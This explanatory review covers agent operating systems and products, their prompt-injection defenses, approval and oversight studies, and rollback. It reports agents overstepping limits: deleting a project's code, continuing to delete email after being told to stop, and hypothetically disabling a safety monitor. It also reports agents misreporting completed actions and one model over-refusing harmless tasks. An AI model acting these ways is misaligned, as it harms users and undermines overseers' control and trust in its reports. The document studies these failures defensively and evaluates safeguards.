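In AgentKernel, if the developer allows an agent to read mail and draft payments but the company running it allows only reading mail, the agent can't draft a payment. When the agent uses a tool, AgentKernel has the ordinary operating system kernel restrict that tool, and any program it starts, to listed files and network addresses. Afterward, AgentKernel compares the record of what happened with the agent's plan, which can reveal actions that the agent reported but never carried out.

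The last restriction is useful against a faulty or malicious tool, but less so when a legitimate tool sends the wrong thing. The kernel can confine a mail program to the company's mail server, but both a proper reply and a leaked bank statement would go through that server. To tell them apart, AgentKernel still depends on its labels and, in unclear cases, on a language model's judgment.

Zou and colleagues report no experiments with AgentKernel, and they leave tests of its speed and security, as well as machine-checked proofs of its guarantees, for later. They compare AgentKernel with six other systems, but the scores are their own ratings, based on documentation and public code. The guarantees also assume that the agent has no way around the three connections, and a single password forgotten in a file could give it one.

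### What have the tests found?

AOHP passed all five of its security checks. It hid account details from the agent, allowed harmless actions without approval, required consent for transfers and payments, refused requests that its policy didn't cover, and removed private details from transaction alerts. But all five checks used one payment app built for the test, with its sensitive fields already marked. They show that the mechanism works when the labels are right, but not how often AOHP would find private data in an ordinary app. Zhao and colleagues also report no test with planted instructions.

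Other defenses have measured attack rates:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (2025) | 152 | 0 | Task success 16–46 points lower |
| SEAgent (2026) | 39.1% | 0% | False alarms in 0–5.1% of tasks |
| IsolateGPT, as tested by Ji and colleagues | 39.1% | 0.8% | False alarms in 5.3–18.3% of tasks |
| Aura (2026) | 40–42%, for a different assistant | 4.4% | One of 35 harmless tasks wrongly blocked |

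The first three rows use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data. IsolateGPT is an earlier defense that gives each tool its own isolated language model.

Costa and colleagues give the fullest account of what protection costs. The figures show the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
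|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper emphasizes that FIDES beats an ordinary agent under the same policies by eight points on average. That is a fair test of its way of hiding text, but a user deciding whether to turn protection on would compare the first and third rows, where banking success falls by almost half. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with hidden values. Protection therefore probably reduces task success less with the models of late 2026.

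When FIDES hid the text but did not apply policy checks, it still let through 21 attacks, about the same as a simpler defense that removes unnecessary tools at the start of a task. Adding the checks reduced that number to zero. However, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and someone protecting a real office wouldn't know in advance which types attacks would use.

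SEAgent's results look better, but its attack rate and its false alarms come from different benchmarks. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with no attacks, and don't report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed. Its rules could well block some of the banking work that FIDES blocks. Ji and colleagues turned the rules off in a separate test with several agents, so the good completion rates there don't show how the rules affect task completion.

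With SEAgent's memory module, average correctness on API-Bank was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for an unprotected agent. The difference came from tasks with two tools, where correctness fell from 74% to 50%. Correctness rose on tasks with one tool and on those with three or more, so some of this variation may be due to chance. A real drop on two-tool tasks would matter, though, because a coordinator often has to combine two tools.

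Aura's result is little evidence that it resists planted instructions. Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial phone assistant, on 45 risky tasks. Only ten tasks involved planted instructions (indirect prompt injection), and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Aura's advantage came from the other 35, which tested problems such as offensive content and careless handling of private information. Aura also ran on a simulated phone with made-up app interfaces, while Doubao had to use the screen, so the two systems differed in much more than their defenses.

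Even a perfect score on ten attacks is weak evidence that an assistant is secure, because one that fails one attack in five would still have about an 11% chance of resisting all ten. *MobileProbe* (2026) notes that benchmarks for phone agents place their attacks by hand at fixed points, so they measure resistance to threats the designers already knew about.

### Who writes the labels?

All the systems that track origins depend on someone labeling data and tools correctly. Labels that are too generous let attacks through, and labels that are too strict block legitimate work. SEAgent's only two false alarms occurred when the agent looked something up on Wikipedia, which was labeled untrusted, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labeling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these false alarms, but it would also let planted text through, because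 anyone can edit Wikipedia.

Missing rules also cause problems. SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids, which helps the agent finish its task. AOHP refuses requests that its policy doesn't cover, which is safer but will frustrate users whose apps have incomplete descriptions. Refusing seems the better default for software that can make payments.

Zou and colleagues argue that labeling memories one at a time avoids most needless blocking. They admit that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources, so that an item gets a less restrictive label than it should, and they rely on the limits on actions to contain the damage. They also argue that allowing only what both the developer and the operator permit protects against careless settings, because an operator can't grant more than the developer allowed. That is true, but it doesn't help if both are too generous,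 and it makes excessive strictness more likely.

They also reply, more broadly, that reliable limits let people give agents more freedom. A company might let an agent browse the web if it knew that nothing on a web page could trigger a payment. This is plausible, and FIDES provides some support. Under the same policies, it completed more tasks than an ordinary agent in three of the four kinds of work. Nobody has tested whether companies would grant more access.

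To reduce the work of labeling, Ji and colleagues propose having a language model suggest labels and a person correct them. Zhao and colleagues want to combine developers' descriptions with automatic detection. Both approaches would save time, but neither determines who is responsible for a wrong label. Zou and colleagues leave open who should write an agent's permissions and how anyone would check that a tool's description matches what the tool does.

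Some conflicts would remain even with better labels. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these on purpose, because a legitimate instruction in an untrusted file looks exactly like a planted one. The system can't tell them apart by the text's origin, and a more capable model couldn't either if the instruction is plausible, so someone has to vouch for the file.

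## When should a person be asked, and can mistakes be undone?

The user could vouch for such a file, but an agent that asked about every file would save little work. Designers of agent operating systems want people to intervene rarely. In an approval request, the system pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse an action. These requests take up the user's attention, but skipping one may let an error through.

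### A simple rule

One way to balance the two is to ask only when the expected harm is greater than the cost of asking:

ask if p × H > c

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, H is the harm it would cause if wrong, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose the invoice agent is ready to submit a payment that has a 2% chance of being wrong. Correcting a wrong payment would cost $500, so the expected harm is $10. An accountant who earns $30 an hour needs two minutes to check it, which costs $1, so the agent should ask. Filing the invoice in a folder may also go wrong 2% of the time, but finding a misfiled invoice might cost only $5. The expected harm is 10 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

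This assumes that the accountant catches every error. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the request prevents p × d × H of harm. At d = 40%, checking the payment prevents $4 of harm and is still worthwhile. At d = 5%, it prevents 50 cents, less than the check costs.

The chance of a mistake, the harm it would do and the burden of asking are all hard to estimate. A benchmark gives an average error rate, not the chance that a particular payment is wrong, and an agent that has misread its instructions may report no doubt. The harm depends on facts the system may not have, such as whether another copy of a file exists. The burden of asking grows with repetition, because an accountant who has answered twenty requests in a morning may check the next one less carefully. A system that weighs each request separately will therefore ask too often.

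### When do the designs ask?

An application agent in UFO2 pauses when it identifies an action that matches a description of risky behavior. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of deleting important files, closing a program with unsaved work and turning on a webcam. Users and administrators can change the description in ordinary language, so a company could add payments to it. The weakness is that the agent pauses only if it recognizes the risk.

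AIOS asks the user to confirm irreversible operations, among which Mei and colleagues name deletion, overwriting and changes of privilege. Ordinary code can recognize these three reliably, but the categories are crude. Deleting a temporary file would trigger a request, while sending an email to the wrong person fits none of the three.

AOHP's requests can include where private data comes from, what it would be used for, where it would go and what would happen next. For example, a request to give a shoe store the user's home address for a delivery estimate is easier to judge than a general request for access to contacts. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to make such requests understandable without interrupting people too much.

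No user tests of these approval features have been reported. The UFO2 and AIOS experiments measured task completion and speed, and AOHP's five security checks showed only that the system asked for approval when its policy required it.

All three designs fall between two extremes of autonomy. At one extreme, the user approves every action. At the other, the agent runs unchecked, which users of coding agents call "YOLO mode". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes people who turn this mode on or approve everything blindly because they are tired of requests. In between, the system can ask the user only about risky actions, have a second model review each action, or apply rules that the user wrote in advance. The level of autonomy can also differ by action. For example, the invoice agent could read files freely, follow a rule for drafts and ask about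 every payment.

### Deciding each time or in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three of these levels. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a professional background in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

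| Who decided | Overreach that went ahead |
|---|---|
| The user, one action at a time | 40% |
| A model that reviewed each action | about 46% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 60% |

The rules covered spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and users could set each one to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

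The rules did not perform best, although they should have if people answered more carefully when a system asked less often. The experiment can't show why, because the three designs differed in several ways at once. It was also a simulation, and some participants may have approved an extra action because it looked useful.

Rules of this kind also depend on accurate labels for what each tool does. In a separate test, Yan had a model label 100 unfamiliar tools from their descriptions. The model chose the same main action as people did for 90% of the tools, but its full set of labels exactly matched theirs for only 69%. If the model misses that a tool can delete as well as read, a rule against deleting won't apply to that tool.

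### Do people notice errors?

An approval request is useful only if the person can tell a bad action from a good one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

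Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), although some of that time presumably went on fixing it.

The researchers planted these defects to be hard to see, so people probably catch a larger share of ordinary errors. But the setup resembles real work in that developers who struggle to review an agent's code sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct, as Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*.

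People who often delegated work to agents found no more defects than people who rarely did. Knowledge of the subject did seem to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. This suggests that an accountant is a better person to ask about an invoice than someone who often uses agents.

Vigilance also faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the pattern fits interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand, in which people described checking less once an agent had done well. The effect of feedback may last longer. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from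 28% to 51%, though practice could also explain some of the increase.

Past approvals are hard to interpret. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. AgentOS is meant to learn from its user's behavior, and it would be risky for such a system to treat a series of hurried approvals as a sign that the user no longer wants to be asked.

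Supervision catches some problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested dark patterns, which are page designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Does it help to approve the plan?

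A user could check the plan before work begins instead of approving each action. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, lets people edit the plan, take over the browser at any point and approve irreversible actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use it for three everyday tasks. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result.

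One of those tasks was to order a pizza. A participant who had also added two side dishes believed the agent's log when it reported all three items in the cart, but there were only two. Editing the plan would not have prevented this, because the plan was fine and the agent failed to carry it out. Several participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working, and nobody can account for such changes in a plan beforehand.

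The study didn't compare people who could edit the plan with people who couldn't, so it can't show whether editing reduced errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Plans are probably most useful for catching a misunderstood goal. In the invoice task, the user can easily spot a plan that ends in "submit payment" instead of "save draft" and correct it in seconds.

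Better displays have had mixed results. In a second study, also with 12 people, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with this display, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

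### Six decisions

Asking for approval is only one of an agent's options. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) distinguishes six decisions that an agent may have to make at any point. Most of the examples in the table come from that paper.

| Decision | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The request is clear, permitted and safe | Archive a particular email |
| Ask | A missing detail would change the result | "Reschedule the meeting", when two meetings match |
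| Refuse | The action is harmful or not allowed | Extract passwords from a shared drive |
| Stop | The task is complete or impossible | The file already has its new name |
| Confirm | The request is clear, but the action is sensitive or irreversible | Delete a billing profile |
| Recover | An earlier step has failed | Repair a failed upload before sending the link |

An agent can ask the user for information or for confirmation. The distinction is useful because confirmation takes only a yes or no, which is easier to give without thinking. UFO2 uses the same waiting state for both.

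Mazaheri and Mazaheri rated 15 benchmarks and found that only two, τ-bench and ToolSandbox, directly score decisions about when to ask a person. Most benchmarks give an agent full marks for reaching the right result even if it should have asked first. The ratings are their own judgments, and the lists of benchmarks in the paper's text and table differ by three entries, but some mistakes would not change the finding that few benchmarks score these decisions directly.

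They also asked eight models to choose among the six decisions in 684 short written situations. Seven models chose correctly 87–95% of the time, and the eighth did so 74% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, but its good judgment about when to act evidently didn't carry over to another part of the test, where it kept only 28% of its usefulness on harmless tasks that contained planted text because it refused too many of them.

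These scores are weak evidence of how the models would do in real work. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote both the situations and the correct answers, and no person checked a sample. The test also showed the models the six options, whereas an agent in the middle of a long task first has to notice that it has a decision to make.

### When an agent reads its authority too broadly

An agent can also fail to ask because it treats an instruction as permission for more than the user meant. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a long job running overnight, and a safety monitor keeps pausing the job. The agent might take the instruction as permission to turn the monitor off.

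Real agents have made similar mistakes. Of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues attribute 50 to agents that understood the task but did more than it required. One user asked an agent to delete only the files the agent had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked without leaving the workspace they were allowed to use. Ordinary permissions can't prevent this, because they allow the agent's actions.

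Letting an agent decide when to ask for confirmation is weak protection, because it has no reason to ask if its plan already treats the instruction as permission. Telling it to ask doesn't guarantee that it will. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

An agent that can't use a blocked delete command may delete the file with a different one, because agents are designed to look for another way when one fails. The check therefore has to apply to the effect, whichever command causes it. Ordinary code outside the agent could block every change to monitoring, permissions or logs until a person approved that exact change, regardless of how the agent had interpreted its instructions.

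### What can be undone?

An agent can ask less often when its mistakes can be undone, because undoing them reduces the harm H. If a user can restore a file with one click, the agent rarely needs permission to edit it. Steinder and Franke want systems to classify actions as reversible, compensable (another action can offset them) or irreversible, and to require extra authorization for irreversible ones.

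| Action | Class | Remedy | What a file-system snapshot restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Reversible | Restore the earlier version | The file |
| Book a hotel | Compensable | Cancel, perhaps for a fee | Only the user's copy of the confirmation |
| Send an email | Irreversible | Send a correction, which may limit the damage | Only the sender's mailbox |

Whether an action can be undone may depend on the circumstances. A hotel booking may be free to cancel until Friday and non-refundable afterward. A mail program that holds each message for ten minutes makes sending reversible for that long. The system therefore has to classify each action at the time, because a fixed label on the tool won't be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help people decide which requests to check carefully.

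Liu and colleagues worry that AgentOS could misunderstand a request such as "clean up my workspace" and delete project files. They propose taking frequent snapshots with file systems such as ZFS or Btrfs, which can keep the old version of data when a program changes it. After a mistake, the Agent Kernel would reverse its steps and restore the whole system "in milliseconds", though nobody has timed this.

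Snapshots work well for the file edit if someone notices the mistake while the snapshot still exists, although restoring a whole folder would also discard anything the user had written there since. Restoring a snapshot after the hotel booking could make things worse, because the user's computer would lose the confirmation while the hotel kept the reservation, and the agent might book a second room. For the email, it would remove the sender's copy but not the recipient's. AgentOS would need a separate log of outside actions that a rollback could not erase.

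### Testing rollback on files

Zhong and colleagues built and tested a rollback system for files, and their 290 reports show why one is needed. Where a report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

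YoloFS is a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots during the work and shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can go back and try something else. Going back restores the files but leaves the conversation unchanged, so the agent should still have a record of why its first attempt failed. Ke's ordinary processes don't combine these features.

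Agents using YoloFS detected and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job, so the agents left them in place, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without it, and needed less input from the user.

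This is better evidence for rollback than any test of the agent operating systems has produced, but 11 tasks is a small sample and YoloFS protects only files. Rollback also can't help once a program has read a secret and sent it elsewhere, so YoloFS has to block access to sensitive files or ask permission first.

Holding the changes until the end replaces many small approval requests with one large review. This should take less of the reviewer's attention, but the reviewer has to find the few bad changes that the agents classed as reasonable. A user study could compare a single final review with approval of each action by planting bad changes among good ones, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with code.

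## Which of these ideas have reached users?

Parts of these designs are already in use, often under other names. OpenAI and Meta offer coordinators that they call personal agents, while a Chinese product released as an agent operating system leaves the planning to other software. Comparing the products by function is therefore more useful than comparing them by name.

### Coordinators sold as assistants

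OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, is the simplest of these systems. It runs as an ordinary program on the user's own computer and chooses its own steps. Liu and colleagues used it as a cautionary example when they proposed AgentOS.

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting among its tasks, most of which involve several applications. Dots come close to AgentOS's Single Port, where users state their goals in one place, but the desktop and the apps are still there.

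In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes the first few days of using a Dot. Each user can have only one, so every topic of the day goes into a single long conversation, which can't be searched. Voorhees moved larger projects into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and left the Dot to manage them. The Dot can also work on the user's Mac, but only on one Mac at a time and only while the ChatGPT app is open on it.

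Meta had announced its own agent, Muse, three weeks earlier. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser that the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It connects to services such as email, calendars, shopping and smart-home devices, according to tbreak, a technology site. Where a service has no public API, Muse can use the website with the user's login. UFO2 and AOHP also use the screen as a fallback.

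A separate computer in the cloud keeps the agent away from the user's own files until the user grants access. It doesn't protect connected accounts, because an agent with permission to delete email can delete it from anywhere.

### Who approves an action?

In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel controls access to the internet and to connected services. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. The user can grant permission to read separately from permission to write, and can limit either to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse is designed to ask about sensitive actions and go ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorized.

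A Dot starts with access only to its own computer and asks for other tools as tasks require them. Voorhees found these requests natural and not annoying. But this is one experienced reviewer's impression from the first week, and the studies of approval suggest that people become less careful with practice. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts.

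Both companies have thus adopted an idea common in the research designs, that something other than the agent should check the actions it proposes. It is unclear how much of each company's check is ordinary code and how much is another language model. This matters because a model that reads the same hostile email as the agent may also be fooled by it.

### Lingji OS and old office software

The Beijing Tongming Lake Information Technology Application Innovation Center released version 1.0 of the Lingji Agent Operating System in December 2026. Beijing Daily's *国内首个开源智能体操作系统在北京发布* (2026) calls it China's first open-source agent operating system. Lingji runs above an ordinary operating system and below the agent framework, which does the planning.

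Xie Tao, the center's director, uses invoicing to explain its purpose. A person can issue an invoice by following the prompts on a website, but an office agent can't do so unless someone has connected it to the invoicing software, even if it interprets the request correctly. A startup used Lingji's components to build a tool that produces the skill the agent lacks.

Lingji offers two ways to connect a program. If a company can't get the source code, a module called Zhiyu turns functions in the existing interface into skills. If developers can change a web application's code, Tuojing lets them use the same code for employees' menus and agents' calls. Xie says many companies can afford to adapt their software for agents but not to maintain the result, because they then have to make every change in a business process twice. Tuojing's shared code addresses this directly, but Zhiyu probably helps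 less, since a skill built on a program's screens may need repair when the screens change.

Gao (2026), in *国内首个开源智能体操作系统亮相*, reports that agents in government offices can use Zhiyu to find documents, check the status of cases and total data across several platforms. Another module lets different agents share memory, as AIOS and MemOS try to do. A white paper issued at the center's conference provides definitions and a reference architecture, which is another alternative to the functions Steinder and Franke propose.

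Beijing Daily reports that a company uses Lingji for inspections and equipment alerts in business parks, and that Lingji supports Xiaomi's agent for watches, earphones and speakers. Neither newspaper gives a success rate or an error rate.

| Product | What it can reach | What plans the work | How it gets consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Files, commands, calendars and websites | The agent | The operating system grants access to the program as a whole |
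| Dots | Connected apps, a cloud computer and one Mac at a time | The agent | It asks for each new tool, and the user can set rules |
| Muse | Connected services, and websites through a cloud browser | The agent | Sentinel sends sensitive actions to the user |
| Lingji OS | Business software and connected devices | A separate agent framework | Its maker lists security controls, but the news reports give no details |

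### What Apple, Google and Microsoft provide

Apple has put several of these protections into iOS 27. NowSecure's *iOS 27 security* (2026), a security company's blog post, lists the tools for developers. An app can require the user to confirm a high-risk tool call, or to unlock the phone before Siri carries out an action. Developers can also describe an action's side effects, which the system uses to decide when to ask for confirmation. Like AOHP's service graph, this feature depends on accurate descriptions.

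Siri needs these protections because the new version can read private data, take in untrusted text and send information out. Willison argues that an assistant with all three abilities is dangerous, and Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* applies this test to Siri. Apple tells developers that it limits what the model may do and treats untrusted content as data, not as instructions. NowSecure considers fixed limits more dependable than markers around untrusted text, because a model may ignore the markers.

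Google has been cautious about changing the desktop. Walker (2026), in *We're one step closer to a desktop experience built for AI agents*, describes Googlebook OS, the system on Google's new Android-based laptops, as a mostly traditional desktop with the Gemini model added. Walker contrasts it with Open Swarm, whose developers call it an operating system for AI. Open Swarm gives each of many agents its own browser and tools, but it is a desktop app that runs on macOS or Windows, and in October it had no launch date.

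Microsoft's UFO2 is research software that people install separately on Windows, so its existence is weak evidence of what ordinary Windows users have.

### Can an application refuse?

Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, has tried booking Airbnbs through Muse and through an agent from a startup called Instinct. He told TechCrunch that this doesn't work very well, and that booking hotels works only a little better (Parekh, 2026, *AI: AI Agents at the App Store Gates*). He wants apps and agents to work together through standards such as MCP, with richer displays than a chat window, and thinks Apple, Google or someone else will have to build a new platform for this.

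That is close to the case for an agent operating system, and it comes from someone who runs a large application. But Airbnb is also part of the problem Chesky describes. It stayed out when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to apps in October 2025, because Chesky thought OpenAI's tools weren't ready, and it has since added AI search to its own app. More than $100 billion a year passes through Airbnb, so it has a good reason to keep customers there. Outside agents may get poor results partly because they have no proper booking function to call.

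Resy, a restaurant-booking service, goes further and will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reports. The concern is reasonable, since agents that check for tables all day could crowd out people who book by hand. But a user whose agent makes one ordinary reservation could also lose their account. Muse's browser can work without a website owner's help, but the owner can still penalize customers for using it.

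OpenAI is also becoming a gatekeeper. According to Parekh, ChatGPT now suggests apps during conversations, and developers' plug-ins go through a review similar to Apple's. OpenAI still depends on Apple and Google to reach phones, and it is working on a phone with its own operating system. For now, Apple, OpenAI, the mail provider or the maker of the payment program could each stop an invoice agent from working on an iPhone.

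### The dispute over Apple's warnings

A platform owner can also discourage agents without blocking them. Apple had warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access, a broad Mac permission, in ways that could expose files, emails, messages and browsing history. It argued that users might not understand the risk and that more autonomous agents would increase it. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Apple's response in a November test version of macOS 27.3.

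Apple split one broad permission for controlling the computer into two and encouraged users to limit each app to the folders or programs it needs. Users can also make an app ask for permission every time. The menu bar shows a reminder when one app uses the more powerful permission to control another.

Several early testers objected that they couldn't dismiss the reminder. One tester accepted the need for warnings but called this one "super annoying", especially for window-arranging apps that the tester had already approved.

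A window manager does much the same thing every day, so a constant reminder about it gives the user no new information and may lead people to ignore the menu bar. An agent can act differently on every run, so permission granted last month is weaker evidence that today's action is harmless. Apple could let users hide the reminder for window managers and keep it for agents, but it would then have to decide which apps count as agents.

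Apple already makes similar decisions about backup programs and assistive technology, whose developers can apply to keep the old behavior for new installations. Apple also makes Siri, which competes with Dots and Muse, so it has a commercial reason to make rival agents look risky, whether or not that influenced these changes.

The new rules apply only to new requests, so an agent that already has full access keeps it. A December test version added an option for apps to request particular private folders instead of the whole disk (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). This limits what an agent can damage, and it doesn't add a reminder to every action.

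### How many users, and how many correct results?

OpenClaw's 100,000 stars on GitHub show that many people found it interesting. A star works like a bookmark, so the count doesn't show how many people installed the program or whether it completed their tasks. Parekh gives ChatGPT's weekly audience as 1.2 billion people. OpenAI could offer Dots to all of them, but the figure doesn't show how many use Dots. Even an exact count of users would be weak evidence of accuracy, because people may keep using an agent whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

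Accidents are just as hard to interpret. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and it deleted files from her Mac. Yan appears to describe the same accident, but says the agent deleted messages from her inbox. If secondhand accounts of such a widely shared accident disagree about what was lost, a collection of such accounts can't provide an error rate. Calculating one would also require knowing how many tasks went well.

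Data from daily use could supply that number, and it could reveal errors too rare for a laboratory test. Suppose an agent completes 396 test tasks, the size of MultiVerse, without one destructive mistake. The highest rate of such mistakes that is still reasonably consistent with this result is the rate p at which a perfect run would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁹⁶ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.75%

At a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.75% would mean 7,500 destructive mistakes daily. The true rate might be far lower, but the test was too small to show whether it is.

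Daily use would also show which tasks people actually delegate, which AOHP's test with OpenClaw could not.

Unlike benchmarks, operating data doesn't come with a record of the right answers. Complaints and cancelled actions would miss any error the user didn't notice. To catch these errors, a maker could ask a random sample of users to let independent reviewers check their completed tasks against the original requests. A thousand such tasks would be enough to estimate an ordinary success rate to within about three percentage points, but rare accidents would still require incident reports from all users.

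Meta could publish how many actions Sentinel allowed, blocked and sent to users for approval, and how often users refused. These figures would be useful and would reveal very little about any individual. A high refusal rate would suggest that Muse often proposes the wrong action. A rate near zero would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that Muse usually proposes the right action or that users approve actions hurriedly.

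It is unclear whether OpenAI or Meta has released data of this kind for Dots or Muse. Meta is working on a confidential version of Muse that would prevent the company from seeing what happens in a user's workspace. This would improve privacy, but Meta would then have to rely on volunteers to find out how often the agent makes mistakes.
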